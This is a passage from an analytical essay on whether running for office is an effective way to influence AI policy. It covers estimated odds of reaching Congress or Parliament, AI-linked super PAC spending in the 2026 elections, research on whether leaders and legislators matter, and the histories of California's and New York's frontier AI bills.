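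Even an accurate rate wouldn't show that taking a staff job improves anyone's chances. Staffers gain experience and contacts, but even before they started, they were unusually keen on politics and able to win a competitive job. 80,000 Hours couldn't separate the two effects. It also suspected that a few graduates of the top law schools have a very high chance of reaching Congress and most have almost none, so the average would be wrong for nearly all of them. It expected those few to have charisma, strong self-belief, political contacts and views that are mainstream in their home district. Overall, it judged that a motivated person who could enter a top law school or become a staffer probably has a better than 1 in 100 chance, and that the most politically able might do better than 1 in 10. For most other people, it put the odds at worse than 1 in 100.

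State legislators have a stronger record than either group. Just under half of that Congress, 267 of the 535 members, had served in a state or territorial legislature. The United States has roughly 7,400 state legislators. If they serve six to ten years on average, which is another guess, the same method gives each a chance of between 1 in 55 and 1 in 33 of reaching Congress. The chance would be higher if we counted only those who try. A first campaign for a state seat, like Ana's, is therefore a common first step towards Congress, though these figures don't show how many first-time candidates win a state seat.

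80,000 Hours thought that even a 1 in 100 chance of a seat in Congress could be worth years of work. It divided a $4 trillion federal budget equally among the members and assumed that their opinions could redirect a tenth of it. Each member would then redirect about $750 million a year, so a 1 in 100 chance of becoming one would be worth $7.5 million. But this calculation divides a joint result equally, which is the same mistake Parfit's rescuers made. A member whose vote is never decisive, or whose replacement would have voted the same way, redirects far less than an equal share.

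### The odds in Britain

80,000 Hours' *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012) estimates the odds of reaching political office in Britain. At the time, 1 person in 96,000 was a member of Parliament (MP), 1 in 2.7 million was in the cabinet and 1 in 62 million was prime minister. Because MPs are replaced over time, about 1 in 20,000 Britons sits in the House of Commons at some point. For Oxford graduates the chance was about 1 in 500, and for graduates of its philosophy, politics and economics degree it was about 1 in 125.

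Most of those graduates never sought office either. To find people who had, 80,000 Hours traced 22 former presidents of Oxford's student union and of the Oxford Union, a debating society, starting in 1974. Ten had gone into politics in some form, and four had become MPs. Allowing for a few people it couldn't trace who might have tried and failed, 80,000 Hours estimated that someone with similar ability and connections who tried to become an MP had perhaps a 1 in 3 chance. The estimate rests on only about a dozen attempts, so one more MP would have raised it to about 2 in 5, and one fewer would have lowered it to 1 in 4.

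Two of the four MPs became ministers, one for sport and the other for immigration. 80,000 Hours counted both as having reached the cabinet, but their posts ranked below it, and two people are too few to give a rate. To estimate the chance of becoming prime minister, 80,000 Hours used a longer record, in which nine of the 13 prime ministers since 1940 had been to Oxford. It estimated that a former president of either body who was already an MP might have up to a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplying by the 1 in 3 chance of becoming an MP gives 1 in 300 for such a student still at Oxford, and 80,000 Hours gave a range of 1 in 300 to 1 in 500. The pattern has continued since then. All five people who became prime minister between 2016 and 2024 had studied at Oxford, and one, Boris Johnson, was a former president of the Oxford Union.

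British parties choose their own candidates and normally let sitting MPs stand again, so newcomers compete for the remaining seats. Most MPs worked for 15 to 25 years before entering Parliament, and many lost at least once. Among the former presidents, John Grogan ran repeatedly before winning his seat 15 years after leading the student union, and Damian Green lost his first race. Running costs a candidate an estimated £15,000 to £40,000 personally, including lost earnings, and losing candidates get none of it back.

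Running more than once improves a candidate's odds of winning. Three independent attempts with a 1 in 10 chance each would give a 27 percent chance of at least one win. The real chance is lower because the attempts aren't independent. Whatever made a candidate lose badly the first time is usually still there the second time.

### How the choice of seat changes the odds

A lifetime average says little about a particular race. A US candidate usually has to win twice:

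P(winning the seat) = P(winning the primary) × P(winning the general election, given a primary win)

Suppose Ana's party always wins her district and the sitting senator is retiring. If she is one of five equally strong candidates in the primary, she has about a 1 in 5 chance of the seat, because whoever wins the primary is almost certain to win the general election. If the senator runs again, Ana's chance of winning the primary might be 1 in 30. If the district is safe for the other party, she may easily win her own party's nomination, perhaps because nobody else wants it, but then have a 1 in 50 chance in November. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same person could have a good chance in one district and almost none in another.

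Incumbents overwhelmingly beat newcomers, according to Adam Kovacevich, the founder of a technology trade group, who was interviewed in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). But Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in Utah, and Angela Gonzalez-Torres unseated Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, in November. Most newcomers still have a better chance if they wait for an incumbent to retire or for a year when voters turn against the other party.

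### Four candidates linked to AI safety

Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI and pandemic policy, had never held office when he ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. He sought the Democratic nomination in the new 6th district, which leaned Democratic and had no incumbent, and campaigned more on preventing pandemics than on AI. His main support came from a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The super PAC, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. Outside groups supporting Andrea Salinas, a state representative, spent far less, but she beat him by about 37 percent to 18.

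Alex Bores started from a much better position in 2026. He was a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law, and he was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan that Jerry Nadler was giving up. His main rival, Micah Lasher, was also an assembly member and took a similar position on AI. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and was endorsed by him, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher was the favourite, and he won by about 39 percent to 35.

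Published figures for what AI groups spent on that race run from $21 million to $27 million. There is little dispute about Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation and spent about $8 million against Bores. The disagreement is over how much the other side spent for him:

- About $13 million is the figure that NOTUS gave for Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal filings to count $21.3 million from the two networks combined, which also leaves about $13 million for Public First.
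- About $15 million is the later figure for Public First in NDTV Profit and in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The extra $2 million may be money that Public First gave to other committees, which would then appear in the filings under their names.
- The $19 million in Rogelberg's report covers all the super PACs that backed Bores over AI safety, including Public First. Adding Leading the Future's $8 million gives the total of $27 million.

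All these counts leave out $10 million that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent to promote Lasher. With that included, outside groups spent about $18 million to stop Bores and $19 million to elect him, so he didn't have the large spending advantage that the AI figures alone suggest.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, ran for Congress in the state's 11th district, which covers San Francisco and which Nancy Pelosi was leaving after almost 40 years in the House. The district is so Democratic that both candidates in November were Democrats. Organised labour and Pelosi supported Wiener's opponent, the city supervisor Connie Chan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Public First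 gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026) reported that he led by 55 percent to 44 with 57 percent of the vote counted. Chan conceded, though she expected the gap to narrow significantly.

Manny Rutinel is the only one of the four who had to beat an incumbent. A Colorado state representative who had promoted state AI laws, he ran in the 8th congressional district, which the state's mapmakers drew to be competitive. The incumbent, Republican Gabe Evans, had won it in 2024 by less than a percentage point. CBS News' *Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel projected to unseat Republican Congressman Gabe Evans* lists the district among a handful of toss-up seats that could have decided control of the House. Rutinel gave up his state seat in September to campaign full time and won by about 56 percent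 to 41. Super PACs spent more than $32 million on the race, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026), but that total covers groups of every kind on both sides, so it doesn't show how much came from people who cared about AI.

More is known about the AI money in Rutinel's primary. He beat Shannon Bird in June, as Slevin (2026) reported in *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary*. Public First's nonprofit arm gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino candidates. The fund reported spending $1 million on ads for Rutinel and $1 million on ads against Bird. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* explains that this was legal, but that the fund didn't have to reveal where the money came from until after the vote.

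Four races are too few to estimate a success rate. Two wins in four would be a remarkable rate for Congress, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 93 percent. These candidates are also well known partly because they were strong enough to attract money and reporters, so counting only them leaves out people who tried and made little progress.

Of the four candidates, the three who had already won state office either reached Congress or lost narrowly, while Flynn, who hadn't, finished far behind despite having the most outside money in his race. His case is the closest match for a newcomer like Ana if she runs straight for Congress. One case can't show that a newcomer will lose, but it fits the older evidence that about half of Congress came up through state legislatures. The year also mattered. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's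 party typically loses seats in midterm elections and that voters in 2026 were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. A Democrat as able as Rutinel could easily have lost the same district in a better year for Republicans.

### What the two AI networks spent

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and supports federal preemption of state AI laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First started some months later to oppose it. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Both networks have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

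Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. The total, more than $117 million, is well above the $79 million that Stan cites from the writer Molly White's tracker for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. This is partly because the tracker's figure covers only Congress. Leading the Future, for example, also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

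Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and many candidates are little known. By Sledge's count, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, over 40 percent of it on the Bores race. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The largest exception came in the final weeks, when two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

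### Why the win rates don't show what the money did

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and 10 of them (59 percent) won. Leading the Future, a network that wants less regulation, had 41 winners out of 48 (85 percent), with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published the figures. On these numbers, Leading the Future seems to have spent its money better.

But a group can achieve either record without changing a single result. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who would each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help, and 8 who would each have a 40 percent chance. Even if its money has no effect, it should expect 38 of the 40 and about 3 of the 8 to win, or 41 of 48. A group that backs 7 candidates with a 95 percent chance and 10 with a 35 percent chance should expect about 10 wins from 17, also without affecting any race. These chances are made up, but the first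 example resembles what Leading the Future did. It supported many candidates in safe seats, including many with little record on AI.

A group might give money to a sure winner for other reasons, such as getting a hearing from them later. That may be sensible, but the candidate's victory is no evidence that it worked. After Leading the Future paid for Donalds's advertisements, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

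Counting candidates also gives a $50,000 contribution the same weight as a $15 million one. Almost a quarter of the money Public First says it spent went to the Bores race, which counts as one loss among seven. In *Election results*, White tallies primary spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups together. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their money was on the winning side, because some of the most expensive efforts failed.

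The national swing to the Democrats further complicates the comparison. Stan notes that most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. Without the money, they might have lost by more, or by the same amount. A group's win rate in such a year depends heavily on how many candidates it backed from each party.

A better test would compare each candidate's chances just before the money arrived with the result. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi had favoured Rutinel in his primary since December, about six months before Latino Victory Fund's advertisements for him appeared, so his win is weak evidence that Public First's $2 million mattered. Bores's result is harder to interpret. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved, and that he finished within a few thousand votes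 of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Something clearly helped him, but his supporters' money, the publicity and his own campaigning all came in the same months, so their effects can't be separated.

If Public First's money decided any race, it was most likely the North Carolina primary in which Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee had more than $1.6 million in help from one of the network's super PACs. Published accounts conflict on how close the race was. NDTV Profit describes a narrow win, which a million dollars or so could have decided, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed to primary victory".

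A newcomer probably can't count on this kind of help. Foushee was already in Congress, and Bores, Wiener and Rutinel were state legislators with a record on AI before Public First spent anything on them. Ana would most likely have to win her first race with money from friends, colleagues and local donors.

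## How much can an office-holder do about AI?

If Ana wins her seat, she will have one vote among several dozen in her state's senate, and the governor can veto any bill she helps pass. The difference she makes will depend on what she does that her opponent wouldn't have done. Nobody has measured this for AI policy, but economists have tested more generally whether it matters who holds a post.

### Does it matter who is in charge?

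Leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, so if growth picks up under a successor, it might have done so anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of a heart attack doesn't depend on the economy. Of the 1,108 national leaders who held power between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since trouble in a country can prompt an assassination, and had enough economic data to study 57 of the rest.

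For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared the country's average growth in the five years before with the five years after. The variance of the changes was 31 percent higher than normal, whereas it should have been no higher if leaders made no difference. They estimated from this that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five leaders in six) adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16 percent larger.

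The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points, and it was strongest where autocrats ruled without a legislature or political parties. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change a democracy by leading it, but it doesn't prove that democratic leaders are interchangeable. When a president dies, the successor usually comes from the same party, and the test can't detect an effect if the two govern alike. A prime minister could also transform AI regulation without changing national income within five years.

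Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones made a difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and found a statistically significant effect for only a few.

### Do legislators vote differently from the people they beat?

*Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) examined 915 US House elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48 and 52 percent of the vote. Luck largely decides races that close, so districts that narrowly chose a Democrat should otherwise resemble those that narrowly chose a Republican. Each representative had a score from 0 to 100 for how liberally they voted on about 20 prominent measures in each Congress. Narrowly elected Democrats scored 47.6 points higher on average than narrowly elected Republicans, so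 the two parties' representatives voted very differently even in evenly divided districts.

Lee and his colleagues also tested whether electoral pressure pulls representatives towards the centre. A Democrat was 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election where a Democrat had narrowly won than where one had narrowly lost. If representatives ignored the pressure, those from the narrowly won districts should score 0.48 × 47.6, or about 22.8 points, higher after that election. If candidates in a weak position moderated their views, the gap should be larger. The actual gap was 21.2 points, so there was no sign of moderation.

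*A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”* (Button 2018) repeated the analysis with newer methods and elections up to 2012, and got the same results. *How Do Voters Matter?* finds contrary evidence in redrawn district boundaries. It reports that when a district gains Democratic voters, its representative votes further to the left, and that a change in which party holds the seat explains only part of the shift.

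So in a close race between the parties, the winner makes a large difference to how the district's representative votes. Ana's case may be different, because if she loses the primary in a safe district, somebody else from her party will take the seat. You can't tell much from their shared party about how the two would differ on AI. Fiefia and Obernolte, who wrote bills on frontier AI, are Republicans, while Wiener, Bores and Trahan are Democrats. Voting scores also don't measure much of what a legislator can contribute, such as writing a bill or persuading colleagues to take one up.

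### A politician's share of the budget

In 2014 the researcher Paul Christiano tried to put a number on a political career. His model, published as 80,000 Hours' *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, estimates how much British public spending a graduate of Oxford's philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) degree could expect to direct by going into politics. It has four steps:

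1. PPE graduates made up about 5 percent of MPs and 20 to 25 percent of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. Christiano took a figure in between and gave them 1/6 of the influence of all MPs and ministers.
2. About 200 British students take the degree each year, and between a fifth and a third of them want a political career. One capable and motivated graduate therefore has about 1/50 of the group's influence, or 1/300 of the influence of all MPs and ministers.
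3. MPs and ministers have about 1/8 of the influence over policy. Christiano reached this by halving three times, to allow for voters, for officials and regulators, and for other players such as financial interests. Policy in turn determines about half of how money is spent, which leaves MPs and ministers with 1/16 of the influence over spending.
4. The government's budget in 2013 was £720 billion.

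Multiplying these together gives:

£720 billion × 1/300 × 1/16 = £150 million

Christiano then reduced the total, because a politician can't spend this money as freely as a philanthropist. Someone with unusual aims has to bargain for support and might keep only a quarter of their influence, while someone with widely shared aims might keep all of it. Politicians also work partly by shifting precedents and expectations, which makes it hard to achieve anything specific, so he counted only 1/5 to 1/2 of what remained. Together these cuts leave 1/20 to 1/2 of the original figure, or £7.5 million to £75 million.

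The result already allows for the chance of never reaching office, so multiplying it by the odds of winning would count that chance twice. The value of a seat to someone who already holds one can be estimated from the £45 billion a year that MPs and ministers influence in the model. Divided equally among 650 MPs, that is about £69 million each per year before the cuts, although a minister would have far more than a backbencher.

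Christiano expected his estimate to be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and thought further research would probably lower it. The fractions in the third step are his own judgements, because he found no academic consensus on how much influence MPs and ministers have. The model also credits each politician with a proportional share of a joint result, which is a poor guide to what one person changes, as Parfit's example of the miners shows.

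An estimate based on government spending leaves out even more if the aim is to regulate AI. A budget can be divided, so an MP who moves £1 million from one programme to another has achieved something definite, whereas a bill either becomes law or doesn't. A law that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model may also cost the government very little. Christiano suggested that an estimate for regulation should start from how far it can change private activity, which he expected to be much harder to work out. For AI, the estimate would have to start from the amount of risk that regulation could remove, and nobody knows that amount.

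The other adjustments could raise or lower the estimate. Only a few legislators write AI bills, so one who specialises in them may have much more than a proportional share of the influence. But a rule about frontier models is an unusual and specific aim, so Christiano's largest discount would apply. The histories of particular laws are therefore better evidence of what a legislator can do.

### How California vetoed one AI safety bill and passed another

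In California, an outside group that proposes a bill or helps to draft it is called a sponsor. State legislator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

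The companies got the bill changed before it reached the governor. Anthropic asked for amendments in July, and Wiener accepted several of them in August. The amended bill no longer created a new state agency for frontier models, and it limited the attorney general's power to sue a company for poor precautions before any harm had happened. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which Rogelberg describes as tentative support. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, whose seat Wiener won two years later.

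Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Rogelberg reports that Newsom thought it was too broad and feared it would stifle innovation. In his veto message, he also complained that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, which sounds like the opposite objection. California's legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, but it hasn't done so for more than four decades.

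Newsom then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that would protect whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, in line with the report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

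Newsom's influence is the easiest to see, because SB 1047 would have become law if he had signed it. Wiener's influence was largest at the start, since few legislators would have spent a year on such a bill in 2024, and he brought the subject back after losing. By mid-2025, though, Newsom's experts had recommended most of what SB 53 contained, so another legislator might have carried a similar bill. The sponsoring groups supplied ideas, drafting and campaigners, but they couldn't introduce a bill. Anthropic's amendments weakened SB 1047 but didn't prevent its veto. Its support for SB 53 probably helped more, because Newsom could no longer assume that every leading AI company opposed regulation.

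### How New York's RAISE Act passed and then shrank

Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes carried it in the state senate. The legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025. Gizmodo summarises the act as requiring the largest AI companies to write, publish and follow formal safety procedures. The version passed in June also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

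Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it in the next session, and Hochul reportedly first proposed replacing most of the text with California's. After negotiations, she signed the bill in December 2025, about a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. The legislature passed the agreed changes in early 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

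| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Model costs over $100 million to train | Developer has over $500 million in annual revenue | Model costs over $100 million to train | Developer has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Bars release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
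| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Bores kept the shorter reporting deadline, and the deal added a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But in both states, the governor agreed to sign only if the rule that would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model was dropped. A developer can comply with either law by publishing a plan, following it and reporting what goes wrong. These disclosures make dangerous practices easier to spot, but how much they lower catastrophic risk depends on whether anyone acts on them.

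### Colorado's law and Obernolte's bill

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk. Manny Rutinel was one of its sponsors in the state house. Governor Jared Polis signed it while publicly expressing misgivings, and legislators later postponed its start date. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department then sued. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on giving people notice. Passing the 2024 act did not secure its original requirements, which never took effect.

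Jay Obernolte has had a different kind of influence, as one of the few Republicans in Congress willing to write rules for frontier developers. The June 2026 draft he wrote with Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). A typical Republican in Obernolte's seat would probably not have asked for that money.

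### What changed when Lasher won instead of Bores?

New York's 12th district allows a rare comparison between a candidate and the person who won instead, because Bores and Micah Lasher served in the same legislature and had to take positions on the same bill. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios. Before the vote, Brad Carson, who leads a group that spent heavily for Bores, told Newsday that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and added, "We win either way." After winning the primary, Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

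If Bores and Micah Lasher would vote the same way on AI bills, electing Bores would have changed no votes. They are more likely to differ in how much time they spend on AI. Bores had written the RAISE Act and made AI central to his campaign. In April 2026, the Lasher campaign's *Platform and Policies* had twelve sections on subjects from housing to foreign policy, but none on AI. Lasher may still become active on the subject. He was once Hochul's policy director, and at his victory party she recalled him bringing her 220 ideas, according to The Nation's *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*. But a member of Congress can take the lead on only a few subjects, and AI would probably have been one of them for Bores.

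The race may also have influenced politicians elsewhere. Adam Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send politicians a signal. Leading the Future wanted them to believe it would target them if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to believe it would protect them. Bores's narrow loss doesn't clearly confirm either message.

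It is harder to say what would have happened without Wiener, because other legislators may have learned from his bills. The federal draft of June 2026 defined catastrophic risk with almost the same figures as SB 53. Utah's HB 286 put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, also close to SB 53's threshold. These matches suggest that people copied his text. SB 53, HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act also all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but that isn't evidence of copying from Wiener, because President Biden had used the figure in a 2023 executive order, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

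If other states and Congress copied Wiener, his influence extends well beyond California. But legislators who were ready to copy a bill might have written their own a year or two later. In that case, his main achievement was to get such laws passed sooner and make them more similar.

### Prime ministers and presidents

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from 2022 to 2024, took a personal interest in AI safety. In June 2023 he announced the first international summit on the subject, which met at Bletchley Park that November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and several developers agreed to let governments test new models. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was binding. Sunak also turned a small government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which hired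 technical staff to test frontier models.

The Labour government that replaced Sunak's in July 2024 kept the institute he had set up and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Public interest was so high in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, that any prime minister would probably have done something about AI. A prime minister without Sunak's interest in the subject seems much less likely to have brought China to a safety summit and set up a testing body in the same year. But Sunak didn't use his majority in Parliament to pass a law on frontier models, and shortly before the summit he said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

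President Trump has changed AI policy more often. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. That December he approved the sale of H200 chips to China and signed his order against state AI laws. In 2026, however, he set up voluntary testing before release, persuaded six companies to sign an accord, and in October announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

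A president can also apply pressure that no statute provides for. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after a scandal. In their account, the board said it didn't intend to bring him back, but it did so within a week after Trump lobbied its members directly.

These episodes suggest that a democratic leader can matter a great deal on a subject where few laws exist, which doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, who measured growth. The lack of laws also makes a president's decisions easy to undo. Trump could revoke Biden's order in a day because it wasn't a law, and Trump's successor can revoke his orders the same way. Some presidential actions have little effect even if nobody revokes them. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute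 and imposes no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), because only Congress can alter the legal definition.

### Could the next president slow AI down?

In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), Seth Herd argues that a president who was sincerely worried about AI could easily slow its development and impose safety measures. Presidents have often taken control in emergencies, and Herd thinks they have many ways to do so without waiting for Congress. He expects most candidates in the 2028 general election to sound cautious about AI because the public is, so voters will have to pick out the sincere ones in the primaries. This election matters, he says, because careful forecasts put much of the probability of human-level AI in the winner's term, from 2029 to 2033.

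Readers who replied to Herd doubted that AI would decide many votes. Polls from earlier in 2026 support them. In one survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although no other issue had risen as fast. The NBC exit poll in November suggests that AI has become much more important to voters since. The two results aren't directly comparable, because people are more likely to say that AI matters when they are asked about it alone than when they have to rank it against 38 other issues.

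Another reader pointed out that prediction markets gave 10 to 20 already prominent people a combined chance of more than 80 percent of becoming the next president. If that is right, persuading one of them is more realistic than finding a new candidate. But it is hard to judge whether a politician is sincere. Gavin Newsom, who had about a 9 percent chance in those markets, vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which could mean that he takes the risk seriously or that he wanted a compromise with the industry.

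Herd is probably right that a determined president could slow American AI companies for a time. It is less clear that a concerned president would. Sunak was concerned and had a majority in Parliament, but he chose a summit and a testing institute over legal limits. A president would also face warnings about falling behind China, though Herd replies that the two countries could negotiate a joint slowdown. He accepts as valid the concern that a government in control of AI could use it to concentrate power. That is one of the catastrophic risks a slowdown is supposed to reduce, so it matters a great deal who the president is.

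### The limits on every office

A new member of Congress has little control over which bills advance. Committee chairs decide that, and they have usually served for many years. Chairs can also release records, as Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did in November. Those records showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but Lau and her colleagues note that some incoming chairs have lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Newcomers such as Wiener and Rutinel could join the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can help write bills but can't bring them to a vote. The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties, and one of its leaders, George Whitesides, first won his seat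 in 2024.

New members can do more in state legislatures. Fiefia took his seat in January 2025, and in his first year he passed a law that requires social media companies to let users move their data to rival services, according to Broadband Breakfast. But most AI bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law, or about 1 in 9. Ana's calculation used a similar figure, 1 in 10, for the chance of passing a law that would otherwise have failed, but that chance should be lower than the share of all bills that pass.

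Party control can undo years of seniority. Obernolte is trying to pass his bill before 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over the House. Trahan will then be in the majority and may go ahead without him. Her revised version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models. A Republican who wants weaker or otherwise different rules will have much less say over the text.

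Vetoes limit legislators and make governors powerful. Newsom and Hochul each changed the content of a frontier AI law more than any ordinary legislator could have by voting, and Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group asked him to veto it. Democrats gained six governorships in November and now hold 30. The governors and attorneys general who take office in January may therefore have more effect on AI rules over the next two years than most new members of Congress, whose bills Trump can veto.

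Federal preemption could cancel much of what state officials achieve. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar new state rules on the main subjects of HB 286. If Fiefia reintroduced his bill after taking his new seat, the act could void it, although Trahan's revision would let it stand if it were stricter than the federal law. The administration has also tried to override state laws without Congress. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and therefore don't apply. EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argues that neither the commission nor the president has that power.

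No American official can directly regulate a company that trains its models in China and doesn't sell them in the United States. The federal government can make such training harder by restricting access to chips, and in the autumn of 2026 members of both parties tried to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill. Similarly, the British Parliament can set conditions for selling an AI model in Britain, but it can't decide what OpenAI or Anthropic trains in the United States.

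## What have collective efforts on AI achieved?

People who hold no office can try to change what politicians and companies do, but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded. If a law follows a large march, the march may have caused it, or a shift in public opinion may have caused both.

### Rain and the size of a crowd

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to separate these explanations. It studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that grew out of anger at government spending during the financial crisis. The movement held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended. Rain keeps people at home, and once you allow for how often it rains in a county in April, whether it rained that day is unrelated to how conservative the county is. Comparing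 counties where it rained with counties where it stayed dry therefore resembles an experiment in which chance decides which places get a big rally.

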